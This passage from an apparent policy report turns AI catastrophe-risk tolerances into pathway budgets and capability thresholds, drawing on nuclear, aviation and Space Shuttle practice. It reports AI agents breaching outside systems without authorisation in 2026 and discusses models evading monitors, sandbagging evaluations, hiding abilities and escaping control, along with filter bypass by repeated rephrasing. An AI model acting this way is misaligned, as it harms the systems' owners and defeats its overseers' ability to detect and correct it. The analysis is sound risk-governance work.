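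The health goals don't cover contaminated land either. NRC staff pointed out in 1997, with Chernobyl in mind, that land contamination can be a major effect of an accident, but the commission has never set a goal for it. The conditional probability of harm from a given state depends on the kind of harm, so a limit on that state that is strict enough for deaths can be too loose for lost farmland.

### What makes a state worth limiting

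Core damage is useful to regulators because most routes to a serious reactor accident lead through it. Engineers can estimate how often it will happen from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies. The link between core damage and deaths is also fairly stable because it depends on the containment, the weather and where people live, which change slowly. A useful intermediate state for AI needs the same three properties.

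The routes that avoid the state have to come out of the budget. If catastrophes that never pass through the state have a yearly probability of *u*, the limit becomes

P(state) ≤ (*b* − *u*) / *c*.

With a budget of 2 in 100,000, a *c* of 0.5 and no other routes to a catastrophe, the regulator could allow 4 escapes in 100,000 years. If other routes add 0.5 in 100,000 per year, it could allow only 3. If they add 2 in 100,000 or more, they use up the whole budget even with a complete ban on escapes.

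It is hard to find a state that is both easy to count and closely linked to the harm. A state just before the harm has a *c* close to 1, and experts can easily agree on it, but it is almost as rare as the catastrophe. A state further back might occur every year, but more has to go wrong between it and the catastrophe, so *c* depends on more things that can change.

Nuclear regulators partly avoid this choice by limiting core damage and releases separately. The NRC's advisory committee argued in 1993 that separate measures for core damage and containment would prevent a plant from combining excellent core protection with barely adequate containment. An AI regulator could similarly limit how often systems escape and require a minimum probability that the developer can stop an escaped system.

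### Stolen weights and viable pathogens

Most pathways to catastrophe do not require anyone to steal a model's weights. An attacker can use a model through its ordinary public service or download an open one, and a model can escape its developer's control without being stolen. Theft seems a natural event to limit, because it is distinct and a company can spend money to prevent it, but the limit would have to go with a large allowance for other routes. Theft is also hard to count, since copying the weights leaves the original in place and the company may not notice.

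The link from theft to harm is also unstable, because it depends on who steals the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a theft by a foreign intelligence service leads to an engineered pandemic 1 time in 10,000, and a theft by terrorists 1 time in 100. If terrorists commit 1% of thefts, the average *c* is about 2 in 10,000, and an annual budget of 2 in 100,000 allows one theft every ten years. If their share rises to 10%, the same budget allows only one theft every 55 years. Each stolen model may also be more capable than the last, which would raise both probabilities.

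The closest nuclear equivalent is the theft of radioactive material, and the NRC did not try to turn a limit on harm into a limit on theft. It left sabotage and the diversion of nuclear material out of its 1983 goals because it saw no basis for measuring the risk, but said it would do everything necessary to keep such risks very low.

An attacker holding a viable pathogen is a better candidate for the intermediate state. In Chin's model of biological and similar weapons, the hazard is an AI model with dangerous capabilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. An attacker must possess a pathogen before releasing it, so every deliberate release of an engineered pathogen passes through this state. Only accidental releases, such as a leak from a legitimate laboratory, bypass it.

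Possession of the pathogen also has a more stable link to harm than theft does. Once an attacker has the pathogen, the outcome depends mainly on the pathogen and on public health, rather than on the latest AI model. If one such attacker in five would cause a million deaths, a budget of 2 in 100,000 allows a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that an attacker obtains the pathogen. Better vaccines or surveillance would lower *c* and loosen the limit, but an AI model that also helped with the release would raise *c*, and the regulator would have to recalculate.

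The weakness is that nobody can observe this state reliably. An attacker will try to hide it, and if it is as rare as the limit requires, there will be almost nothing to count. Its probability has to come from a model of the steps before it. Touzet and colleagues describe a formula from another proposal that could provide the structure:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability) × P(harm | misuse).

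If "misuse" means obtaining a viable pathogen with AI's help, the first two factors give the probability of the state and the last is *c*. Evaluations of AI models provide evidence mostly about the first factor. Estimates of how many people would try, and how many of them would succeed, have to come from other sources.

### An AI outside its developer's control

For sudden loss of control, an obvious intermediate state is an AI system acting outside its developer's control. Every route in this pathway passes through that state by definition, but this is an advantage only if people agree on the definition. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes two definitions that differ considerably. The EU's Code of Practice refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The *International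 AI Safety Report* refers to systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it.

A model that ignores a shutdown command for an hour might meet the EU's definition but not the report's. The state the EU defines would therefore be more common and have a lower *c*. Either definition could support a valid limit, but a regulator that combined the frequency from one with *c* from the other would get a meaningless result. The NRC had similar trouble with "large release".

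Barrett and colleagues also note a disagreement about whether loss of control is an intermediate state or a harm in itself. The more common view is that it creates a hazardous situation that may lead to harm. If it is a harm in itself, *c* is 1 and the limit on losing control equals the budget of 2 in 100,000. The more common view better fits a tolerance that counts events killing at least a million people, because a system could escape and then do little damage.

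Even with an agreed definition of loss of control, counting cases is a poor way to estimate how often it happens. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, point out that it is fully observable only after it has happened, when it may be too late to reverse. They try to predict it by scoring models on misaligned motives, harmful capabilities and the ability to evade monitoring, then multiplying the three scores. Across 13 models, the product correlated at 0.84 with how often the models pursued a harmful objective undetected in 400 simulated cases.

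That is encouraging evidence that the score can rank models by risk, but it doesn't provide the probability required for the formula. The monitor in the simulations was a single older model, GPT-4.1, and the researchers designed the scenarios to give the models an opportunity to misbehave. A failure rate of 30% in such scenarios could correspond to almost any yearly probability of a real escape.

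Gradual loss of control may not pass through any clear intermediate state. Barrett and colleagues describe scenarios in which, over years, society depends more and more on AI or people stop exercising meaningful oversight. In some versions, accumulated weaknesses cause a loss of control at a trigger point, but nobody knows where that point is. Other versions have no trigger point.

A regulator could choose the point itself, such as when AI systems make most of the decisions in running a country's power grid. That would be easy to observe, but its link to catastrophe would be a guess. Society might also choose to reach that point for good reasons, so limiting its probability would make little sense. For this pathway, direct rules, such as requiring that people remain able to take over running the grid, are probably more useful than a limit on the probability of an intermediate state.

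### Counting near misses

If an intermediate state is too rare for regulators to estimate its frequency by counting, they can look at events that come before it. The NRC does this with events it calls accident sequence precursors. From events at US plants in 1986, its analysts selected those that could have formed part of a serious accident. For each one, they calculated the probability that the remaining protections would fail, given that the event had happened.

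Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hundred reactors have 20 such events in a year, and that each event has a 1-in-10,000 chance of damaging the core. The expected number of damaged cores is 20 × 1/10,000 = 0.002, or 2 in 100,000 per reactor-year. This is a fifth of the limit of 1 in 10,000, and the regulator can calculate it without waiting for an accident.

AI developers now have events that could serve as precursors. In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) repeatedly accessed outside computer systems without authorisation. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that during a test of hacking ability, about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, and Reuters reported that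 Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident in September.

These events show that agents can cross a boundary their developers meant to enforce, which is an early step on some pathways to an escape. They were not losses of control in the sense of the *International AI Safety Report*, because the companies could still stop the agents. A regulator could require companies to report every such event, as nuclear operators report theirs.

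Counting these events would require deciding what counts as one event, since the attack on Hugging Face could be one or 700. The count also depends on how many agents companies run and how many hacking tests they set up, so a rise might reflect more testing rather than more dangerous models. A rate per million hours of agent activity would help, if companies published the hours. Some events also go unnoticed for months. Anthropic's went back to April, but the company disclosed them only at the end of July.

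The conditional probability is harder to establish. Suppose the count for a year is five incidents, none of which led to a catastrophe. Staying within a budget of 2 in 100,000 requires the average chance that one of these incidents leads to a catastrophe to be below 0.00002 / 5, or 1 in 250,000. But even if the chance were 45% each time, all five incidents would end harmlessly about 5% of the time, so with 95% confidence the record rules out only chances above about 45%. To show with the same confidence that the chance is below 1 in 250,000, a regulator would need about 750,000 incidents without a catastrophe.

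Nuclear analysts can work with fewer events because they have a model of the plant that includes a failure probability for each remaining protection. Nobody has an equivalent model of what stands between an agent that breaks into another company's computers and an AI system that kills a million people. Some apparent protections may not be real. The agents may have stopped because they had finished the task or because they lacked the ability to go further, and the second reason would not apply to a more capable model.

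The known incidents are also unrepresentative, because they include only agents that somebody caught. A model that could hide its actions well enough to cause a catastrophe would be less likely to be counted. Reported incidents could therefore fall because agents have become safer or because they have become harder to detect.

Even so, investigators can identify which barriers failed and which held in each incident, then measure in a contained setting how often those that held would have failed too. A company that did this for every incident would start to build the kind of model that the NRC's analysts already have for a reactor, at least for the steps it can reproduce safely.

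## How does a pathway budget become a threshold that can be measured?

The last step in dividing a risk tolerance is to work out which test scores are acceptable with which safeguards. This step is needed because a developer deciding whether to release a model can't observe a yearly probability, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance that an attacker obtains an engineered pathogen, but can measure how the model scores on tests and how often testers get past its safeguards.

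### Capability, safeguards and the limit

Campos and colleagues describe a three-way relation between the tolerance, the risk indicator and the safeguard indicator, which is easiest to see as a formula. Let *L* be the limit for a pathway and *R* the risk that a model would pose without safeguards. If the safeguards remove a share *s* of that risk, the remainder is *R*(1 − *s*), so the developer needs

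*s* ≥ 1 − *L*/*R*.

The regulator's budget of 2 in 100,000 for engineered pandemics allowed a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance that an attacker obtains a viable pathogen. Suppose there is only one developer, and its risk model links scores on a virology test to that chance as follows. (The scores and probabilities are invented.)

| Score on the test | Yearly chance without safeguards | Share of the risk that safeguards must remove |
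|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 in 10,000 | None |
| 50% | 1 in 1,000 | 90% |
| 70% | 1 in 100 | 99% |

The developer can also start from its safeguards. If its best safeguards remove 95% of the risk, *R* can be at most 0.0001 / 0.05, or 2 in 1,000, so the developer has to stop at a score somewhat above 50%. Campos and colleagues think developers will often be in this position, because few safeguards exist against the most serious risks and capability is the main thing a developer can vary. An outsider can run the same calculation on a model already on the market. If the model scores 70% and its safeguards remove 90% of the risk, the developer has accepted a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit.

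No test measures *s* directly, so the developer needs safeguard indicators. For theft, Campos and colleagues suggest a rating of how hard the model's weights are to steal. For misuse, they suggest counting how often people bypass the model's restrictions, in tests or per month of real use. Once a model could do serious harm by itself, they want positive evidence that it won't. One possible measure is the share of its internal components that researchers can explain. As of early 2025, nobody had demonstrated a method that strongly guarantees a large language model won't do such harm.

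A safeguard's test score can also differ from the share of risk it removes. A filter that blocks 90% of dangerous requests may be insufficient for a model that scores 50% in the table, because an attacker can keep rephrasing a request. If the attacker tries 20 phrasings and each has an independent 10% chance of getting through, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The filter then removes only about 12% of the risk from that attacker, unless the developer notices the failed attempts and closes the account.

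### Should the calculation decide?

Campos and colleagues treat the result as binding, and would have a developer stop if it can't reach the required safeguard level. Koessler and colleagues would let risk limits inform a company's capability thresholds but not determine them, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. The company would also consider expert judgement and general principles of safe design, such as using several layers of protection. It could even keep a threshold that looks too lax given the risk estimate, if it had good reasons to distrust the estimate or if the capability brought substantial benefits. Exceeding a risk limit might then lead to a milder response than a ban, such as a duty to notify the board or the regulator, or to run more tests.

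The disagreement is about how to use a very uncertain estimate. If experts put *R* for a score of 50% anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, safeguards might have to remove anywhere from none of the risk to 99% of it. A binding rule requires a single figure, and a company with a product to sell will prefer one near the bottom of the range. But under the more flexible approach, the same company decides when its own estimate is too unreliable to follow. A regulator could let estimates tighten an existing capability threshold but not loosen it. Companies would still have a reason to avoid high estimates, but they would gain nothing from implausibly low ones.

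### Six steps from a scenario to an estimate

Either approach needs a way to estimate *R*. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, by a team at SaferAI, describes a six-step method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

The first step is to choose scenarios, each of which combines an attacker, a target and a method of attack. Standard lists of these give 560 combinations. SaferAI chose nine by looking at which attacks are plausible, which have been common, and where AI would help attackers most. They include phishing, denial-of-service attacks, and ransomware attacks on small and large companies.

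The modellers then split each scenario into factors: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, how likely each stage of an attack is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. Splitting a stage further makes each estimate easier but can leave out routes that an expert would have considered in a single overall judgement.

In the third step, they estimate every factor for attackers who use little or no AI. They rely on past incidents and have at least one expert review each scenario. To test this review, they sent a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities, 3 of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasons. He objected to all three. The test involved only one reviewer, and deliberately wrong figures are easier to notice than an honest mistake that most of his profession shares.

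The fourth step is to choose a benchmark that represents the AI model's ability. It must be relevant to the attack and respected by researchers, and the best models must still score well below the maximum. The cyberattack models use Cybench for factors that involve cryptography or creative use of tools. For breaking into working systems, they use BountyBench, which is based on flaws in real software. The modellers also need to rank the tasks by difficulty. They rank Cybench tasks by the time the fastest human team took to solve each one.

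In the fifth step, experts link the benchmark to the attack. The modellers might ask how likely a criminal group is to develop this type of malware if it has full access to an AI model that can solve a given coding task but nothing harder. Each expert answers for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies within that range. The experts then discuss and revise their answers. A curve drawn through the results gives a probability for models whose ability falls between two of the tasks.

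This can take experts up to a month of part-time work for a single scenario, so SaferAI also had a language model simulate five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. Anterola and colleagues report that a human panel estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. In SaferAI's tests, the simulated experts' answers closely followed those of one of two human groups. Their answers also differed by at most 3.6 percentage points depending on whether the evidence came from Cybench or BountyBench. These results are good evidence of consistency, but five experts simulated by one model may all make the same mistake, and their agreement would not reveal it.

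### Combining the estimates

The last step combines the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which events depend on which others and with what probabilities. Its gates work like those in an aircraft's fault tree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ransomware gang can get into a company's network by phishing, which works 20% of the time, or through a software flaw, which works 25% of the time. If the two are independent, the gang gets in with a probability of

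1 − (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.25) = 40%.

The malware then has a 25% chance of getting past the company's defences, and the company has a 50% chance of paying, so an attempt succeeds with a probability of 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 5%. If 100 gangs each make 20 attempts a year and each success costs $500,000, the yearly damage is

100 × 20 × 0.05 × $500,000 = $50 million.

Now suppose experts judge that an AI model able to solve a certain benchmark task would increase the number of gangs to 120 and the attempts per gang to 30. It would also raise the chance of getting in to 50% and the chance of getting past the defences to 32%. An attempt then succeeds 8% of the time, and the damage is

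120 × 30 × 0.08 × $500,000 = $144 million.

No single factor has grown by more than 60%, but the damage has almost tripled. A threshold based on one ability at a time could easily miss this increase.

To account for the experts' uncertainty about every factor, the modellers run a simulation that repeatedly picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert considers plausible, and calculates the damage. Thousands of these draws give a distribution, which lets the modellers make statements such as "if a model scores above this level, there is a 90% chance that the expected yearly damage exceeds $1 billion". Using one expert at a time preserves correlations between that expert's answers, for example when an expert is pessimistic about every factor. If several factors share a cause, such as the attacker's skill, the network can also include that cause as a separate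 event.

For ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, the estimates suggest that AI would help most with getting into the network and running malicious code there. One of the models also predicts that once AI can solve nearly all of BountyBench, each gang will carry out substantially more attacks in which it both locks a company's data and threatens to publish it. SaferAI expects the increase to be large enough for firms that track cyberattacks to notice. This may be the most valuable kind of result, because other people can check it. If the attacks don't increase, some of the estimates will need revising. But AI and criminals' habits are both changing too quickly for anyone to confidently attribute a trend to one level of AI ability.

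*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* assumes that attackers have full access to an AI model's dangerous abilities because they have bypassed its safeguards or modified an open model. Its estimates therefore correspond to *R*, the risk without safeguards, and a developer still has to work out how much of that risk its safeguards remove.

The method also needs a limit to compare the estimates with. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* recommends working out how each scenario relates to the broader category it represents, then converting the general limit into one for that scenario. For example, if ransomware against small companies caused a tenth of all harm from cyberattacks, it might get a tenth of the cyber budget. But the paper doesn't carry out this conversion or produce a total for all AI risk. The team found that only very detailed scenarios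 could be estimated credibly, so they had to give up some breadth.

### Holding AI-enabled cybercrime to a billion dollars

Anterola and colleagues carry the calculation through to a required level of safeguards, but only for cyberattacks, and they don't start from a share of an overall tolerance. They calculate each pathway's expected yearly harm as *N* × *P* × *h*, where *N* is the number of attempts, *P* is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the harm from a success. They count only the harm that AI adds.

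The calculation starts from an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate includes spending on defence but not stolen intellectual property or damaged reputations. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion, so starting from reported losses would give a far lower figure.

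They divide the $500 billion among ten pathways. Phishing for passwords, for example, accounts for 80 million attempts a year, of which 10% succeed and cost $10,000 each, or $80 billion in total. They then assume that a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, would add 20% more attempts if anyone could use it through a public service, and that 12% of these would succeed:

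16 million × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion.

For attacks on large organisations, they take the success rate from a cyber range, a simulated network on which testers can safely measure hacking ability. The range requires 32 steps to take over a company's network, and Mythos Preview completed all of them in 6 out of 10 attempts. Applied to 5,000 additional ransomware attacks on large companies, which cost $4 million each when they succeed, this gives

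5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion.

The ten pathways add up to $67.9 billion of added harm a year. The reference level is $1 billion, the amount of property damage in California's definition of a catastrophic risk. Exposure is the harm relative to unrestricted public access, and safeguards would have to reduce it to 1 / 67.9, or about 1.5%, to keep the harm below the reference level. In the three-way relation, *L* is $1 billion, *R* is $67.9 billion and *s* has to be at least 98.5%.

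They also estimate exposure for several ways of releasing a model:

| Who can use the model | Exposure compared with public access | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download it | 200% | $135.8 billion |
| Public service | 100% | $67.9 billion |
| Public service with safety filters | 45–60% | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.1–9% | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff | About 0% | Less than $0.01 billion |

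The ranges appear because some attackers are harder to exclude than others. A petty criminal will probably fail a customer check, but a state can set up a front company that passes.

Anterola and colleagues assumed the exposure figures, as they did most of the other inputs. To confirm that vetting reduces exposure to 1.5%, an auditor would have to measure how often false identities pass the checks, how often users get round the model's refusals, how often criminals take over legitimate accounts, and how secure the weights are. Some of these measurements may not be public. The 1.5% is therefore a target for auditors to check a company against, and nobody knows whether any company meets it.

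### How much depends on the assumptions?

The exposure the company could allow depends on the cost of cybercrime without AI. If that cost were $100 billion a year instead of $500 billion, public access would add $13.6 billion and the company could allow an exposure of about 7%. At $1 trillion, it could allow only 0.7%. Public access would add more than $1 billion across the whole range, and Anterola and colleagues limit their strong claims to this conclusion.

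That conclusion also holds if AI helps defenders. The calculation leaves out this help, which could be considerable against phishing and common malware. Even if it cancelled out all the added harm from the two least skilled groups of attackers, about $18 billion in added harm would remain. The calculation may also be too low in another respect, because it applies the higher success rate only to the additional attempts, and existing criminals can use AI too. If the 80 million phishing attempts that happen anyway also succeeded 12% of the time instead of 10%, they would add another $16 billion.

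The success rate for large organisations is especially doubtful. Anterola and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of the separate stages of such an attack, taking most of them from SaferAI's ransomware scenario. The result was 8.4%, about a seventh of the 60% from the range, and they don't resolve the discrepancy. Using the lower figure would reduce the added harm from these attacks from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion. A range is a fixed exercise, so a good score there doesn't establish how often an attack would succeed against a company whose staff are trying to stop it.

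The $1 billion is also a doubtful limit. In California's law, it refers to the damage from a single incident, but the calculation adds up all the damage in a year. Most of the $67.9 billion comes from small crimes, and no number of $10,000 phishing losses would amount to one catastrophe under the law. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and use the figure only as an order of magnitude. As a yearly tolerance, $1 billion would be very strict, since it is 0.2% of the $500 billion that cybercrime already costs. An increase that small would be far too small to detect in an estimate whose confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

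### The harm that a threshold implies

Running the calculation backwards gives the harm that a proposed capability threshold would allow. Under the lowest threshold that Anterola and colleagues recommend, a model needs stronger safeguards as soon as it can complete the whole 32-step range even once. A model that never completes it could stay publicly available. But if the other assumptions stay the same, such a model would still add $49.9 billion of harm a year, about fifty times the reference level of $1 billion, because the range result affects only the attacks on large organisations.

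| Attempts that complete the range | Added harm per year with public access |
|---|---|
| 0 in 10 | $49.9 billion |
| 2 in 10 (GPT-5.5) | $55.9 billion |
| 6 in 10 (Mythos Preview) | $67.9 billion |

The $49.9 billion is probably too high for a weaker model, because the calculation assumes that such a model helps phishers as much as Mythos Preview does. Even so, the table suggests that the range is a poor indicator of total harm from cybercrime. Nearly three quarters of that harm comes from phishing, fraud and simple malware, and a model can help with these without being able to take over a company's network. A regulator with a yearly budget for all cyber harm would need another indicator for these crimes. The range would be more relevant to a regulator concerned with catastrophes, who could leave small crimes out of the total.

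Anterola and colleagues don't derive their lowest threshold from the dollar figures, and say it would stand if those figures changed. Their reason is that no model before 2026 had completed the range, so the first completions mark a new level of ability:

| Model | Released | Average steps out of 32 | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
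| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

These tests had a limit of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), except for GPT-4o's, which had 10 million. Performance keeps improving as the limit rises, so a threshold has to specify the limit. An attacker with more money could still give a model a higher limit than the testers did.

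Such a threshold is useful because outsiders can check it and apply it to every company. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as "High" for cybersecurity and introduced additional safeguards. Mythos Preview did better on the range, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold for it to cross. A shared threshold would have applied to both models. Both had already crossed the lowest one in April, so the more pressing question now is where to put the higher ones. Anterola and colleagues suggest one for finding software flaws without human help and another for breaking into well-defended systems from start to finish.

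The lowest threshold also has a statistical weakness. The proposed rule takes effect only if the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate is above zero, a condition meant to prevent one lucky attempt from triggering it. But with the chosen type of interval, any success meets that condition. One completion in ten attempts, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.25%. The rule can also miss a real ability, because a model with a true completion rate of 5% has a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts. Ten failures rule out, with 95% confidence, only completion rates above about 26%. A rule meant to detect a small but real ability therefore needs many more than ten attempts.

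### Why there is no number for biological weapons

Anterola and colleagues tried to apply the same formula to biological weapons. For cyberattacks, they could compare *N*, *P* and *h* with records of real crimes. But sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that *N* is effectively zero, nobody has observed *P* for a complete attack, and *h* is hypothetical. Experts can still estimate these values, but there are no past attacks to test the estimates against.

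Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the probabilities of success at each stage to estimate the chance of a complete attack. AI is already very helpful with planning, and the best models score about 52% on a test of practical virology knowledge on which experts average 22%. But the later stages depend more on materials, equipment and laboratory skill. If AI raised the success rate of planning from 50% to 100%, the chance of a complete attack would double, but further improvement in planning could not raise it again. Tests of planning therefore provide little evidence about whether the barriers at later stages still hold. Anterola and colleagues think these barriers are weakening as AI tools for design and laboratory automation improve. They also warn that a single low probability for a stage understates the danger when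 an attacker has several ways to complete it.

No available test does all three of the following: cover the whole process, still distinguish between the best models, and have validation across companies. Anthropic's trials of how much a model helps people with relevant expertise come closest. Claude Opus 4 multiplied the scores for their written protocols by 1.82. Opus 4.5 multiplied them by 1.97, just below the warning level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. These differences may be due to chance, because the trials were small and had no confidence intervals. A model that recognises such a trial might also deliberately do worse.

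The proposal for biology therefore describes a future threshold. Experts would estimate how much AI helps at each stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates. The threshold would apply if AI multiplied the chance of a complete attack by a preset factor, such as 2, at the 90th percentile of the results, and if the increase came mainly from the stages that now stop attackers. Nobody has collected those estimates yet. A regulator could set a budget of 2 in 100,000 for engineered pandemics and a limit of 1 in 10,000 on an attacker obtaining a pathogen, but it couldn't yet translate either into a test score.

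### Thresholds with no risk model behind them

Some thresholds use a measurable indicator without any estimate of harm. For AI that speeds up AI research, Anterola and colleagues didn't try to calculate the harm, because nothing comparable has happened before. They looked for a level that would fit the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and proposed a threshold of AI progress at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On Anthropic's own version of the index, the company's best models improved from 145 to 161 points in the 134 days before Mythos Preview, or about 44 points a year. The earlier trend was about 16 points a year, so progress was 2.7 times as fast and did not cross the threshold.

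For loss of control, xAI's framework of August 2025 set a limit on a model's score on a benchmark of dishonesty. To compare that limit with a pathway budget of 2 in 100,000, a regulator would need to know how often a model with a given score would deceive its developer in real use, how often the deception would let it escape control, and how often an escape would end in catastrophe. Without a risk model that estimates these rates, nobody can tell whether the limit is too strict or too lax. The limit does give outsiders something definite to check, unlike a promise to avoid "severe harm".

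### When a benchmark stops working

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score close to the maximum and it can no longer distinguish between them. In December 2025, SaferAI used Cybench partly because models still had room to improve on it. By July 2026, the best score was about 93%, and Anterola and colleagues excluded the benchmark as saturated. If a developer had set its threshold at 60% on Cybench, as in the fictional rule by Campos and colleagues, every leading model might now be above it, and the developer could not tell from the score which ones needed stronger safeguards. The experts' estimates also stop at the hardest task in the benchmark, so they cannot separate two models that both solve it, even though one might pose ten times as much risk as the other.

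Replacing the benchmark means repeating much of the work, because experts have to link the new tasks to each stage of an attack. The Epoch Capabilities Index partly avoids this by adding harder benchmarks as models improve, but a general index is less closely related to any particular danger than a hacking test is.

Scores can also rise because developers train a model on the benchmark's tasks or very similar ones. On a test of dangerous abilities, this makes the model look more dangerous than it is, so the error is on the cautious side. On a test of dishonesty, it can make the model look safer than it is, because a model trained to answer the benchmark's questions truthfully might still deceive people in other situations. Safeguard indicators have the same weakness, since a filter trained on a published list of attacks will do well against those attacks but may do badly against new ones.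 An independent tester can detect both problems by keeping some test items secret.

Developers have more reason to want a low score when a test measures dangerous abilities. Testers who spend little effort, or who don't give the model the tools an attacker would use, will underestimate what it can do. Campos and colleagues therefore want tests to set an upper bound on a model's abilities, using at least as much effort as a real attacker would, and want independent testers to verify the results. The model may also hide what it can do. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* warns that if testing is too weak or the model hides its abilities, every estimate based on the tests will be too low at once. The probability that the tests have missed something could then matter more than any other number in the risk model, but SaferAI's networks don't yet include it.

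## What allowance is made for pathways nobody has listed?

The sum of the budgets is an upper limit on the risk from the listed pathways, but it limits the total risk only if the list is complete. In the regulator's example, the budgets for engineered pandemics, attacks on infrastructure and loss of control add up to 6 in 100,000 per year, and the overall tolerance is 10 in 100,000. If a fourth pathway that nobody has thought of had a yearly probability of 5 in 100,000, the total risk could reach 11 in 100,000 even if every developer met every budget and auditors confirmed it.

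The regulator's 40% reserve is meant for pathways nobody has listed. The figure was a guess. Older industries have dealt with the same problem in several ways.

### Known omissions and unknown ones

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on uncertainty in risk assessments, NUREG-1855, treats incompleteness as a separate kind of uncertainty, alongside doubt about a model's numbers and structure. It distinguishes sources of risk that analysts know about but leave out of the model, such as earthquakes, from those nobody has imagined. For a known source, analysts can calculate a rough upper limit or show that the risk is too small to matter. They can't do either for an unimagined one, so the NRC relies on several layers of protection, safety margins and continued monitoring of the plant.

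Both forms occur in AI. When SaferAI modelled nine kinds of cyberattack out of 560 possible combinations, it knew about the other 551 and could in principle put an upper limit on their combined risk. A form of misuse outside those 560 needs a different kind of allowance.

Aviation has no explicit reserve for unlisted failure conditions. A hundred conditions at 10⁻⁹ each use up the whole 10⁻⁷ that the British authority allowed for aircraft systems. There is room for an overlooked condition only if the aircraft has fewer than a hundred known ones, or if the probabilities of some are well below their limits. Regulators instead monitor designs after approving them. US manufacturers must report certain failures and defects to the FAA. If the FAA finds an unsafe condition likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect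 or repair the aircraft or to operate it differently.

Even this can be too slow. After the first 737 MAX crash in October 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual on how to respond to the fault, but a second plane crashed four months later.

An AI regulator could issue similar orders for a closed model, but not for an open one that people have already copied. The greater difficulty is that aviation regulators often learn about an overlooked condition from a crash. An AI regulator trying to prevent an event that kills a million people can't wait for the first one to reveal the pathway, so it would have to learn from smaller incidents, such as the break-ins by AI agents in 2026.

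### The Space Shuttle in hindsight

NASA has studied in unusual detail how much one of its own risk estimates left out. According to a 2011 news report on the space history website collectSPACE, Shuttle managers once put the chance of losing a vehicle and its crew at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100. One consulting firm estimated between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 in 1982, and another estimated 1 in 35 in 1983. Challenger broke up on the Shuttle's 25th flight, in 1986, and Columbia was lost in 2003.

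After the second accident, NASA built a full risk model of the Shuttle. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used it to calculate the risk at important points since the first flight. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett) reports the result for the first flight as 1 in 12. The news report gives slightly higher figures, 1 in 9 for the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next sixteen. Even at 1 in 12, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was only about 12%. The clean record before Challenger was therefore partly luck, but it made NASA more confident.

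Hamlin found that the risk hardly changed over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and that the large improvements came after events such as the two accidents had exposed those causes. The total risk also rose by about 80% when NASA, to comply with a directive, stopped using Freon to apply insulating foam to the Shuttle's external tank. The change led to more debris hitting the orbiter during launch.

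The second volume of NASA's *System Safety Handbook* (2014) also gives the size of the earlier steps. The redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%, and better protection on the boosters' nose caps cut it by a further 53%. These figures imply a risk of about 1 in 43 before the change to the foam and 1 in 24 after it. An unpublished analysis from 1998 gave 1 in 234, so its estimate was five to ten times too low.

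Engineers already knew about the dangers that caused both accidents. They knew that cold could make the boosters' rubber seals fail, which destroyed Challenger, and that foam from the tank could damage the orbiter, which destroyed Columbia. But they had underestimated how likely these failures were to kill the crew. Benjamin and colleagues therefore put unknown and underappreciated risks into one category. To measure it, they removed from the model what NASA had learned from the two accidents. The actual risk before the 25th flight was about five times what a detailed assessment would have predicted at the time. Before the 87th flight, it was still about three times the predicted risk.

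These multiples also come from a model, which includes only the dangers people had discovered by the time they built it. If the Shuttle had other dangers, the true multiples were higher.

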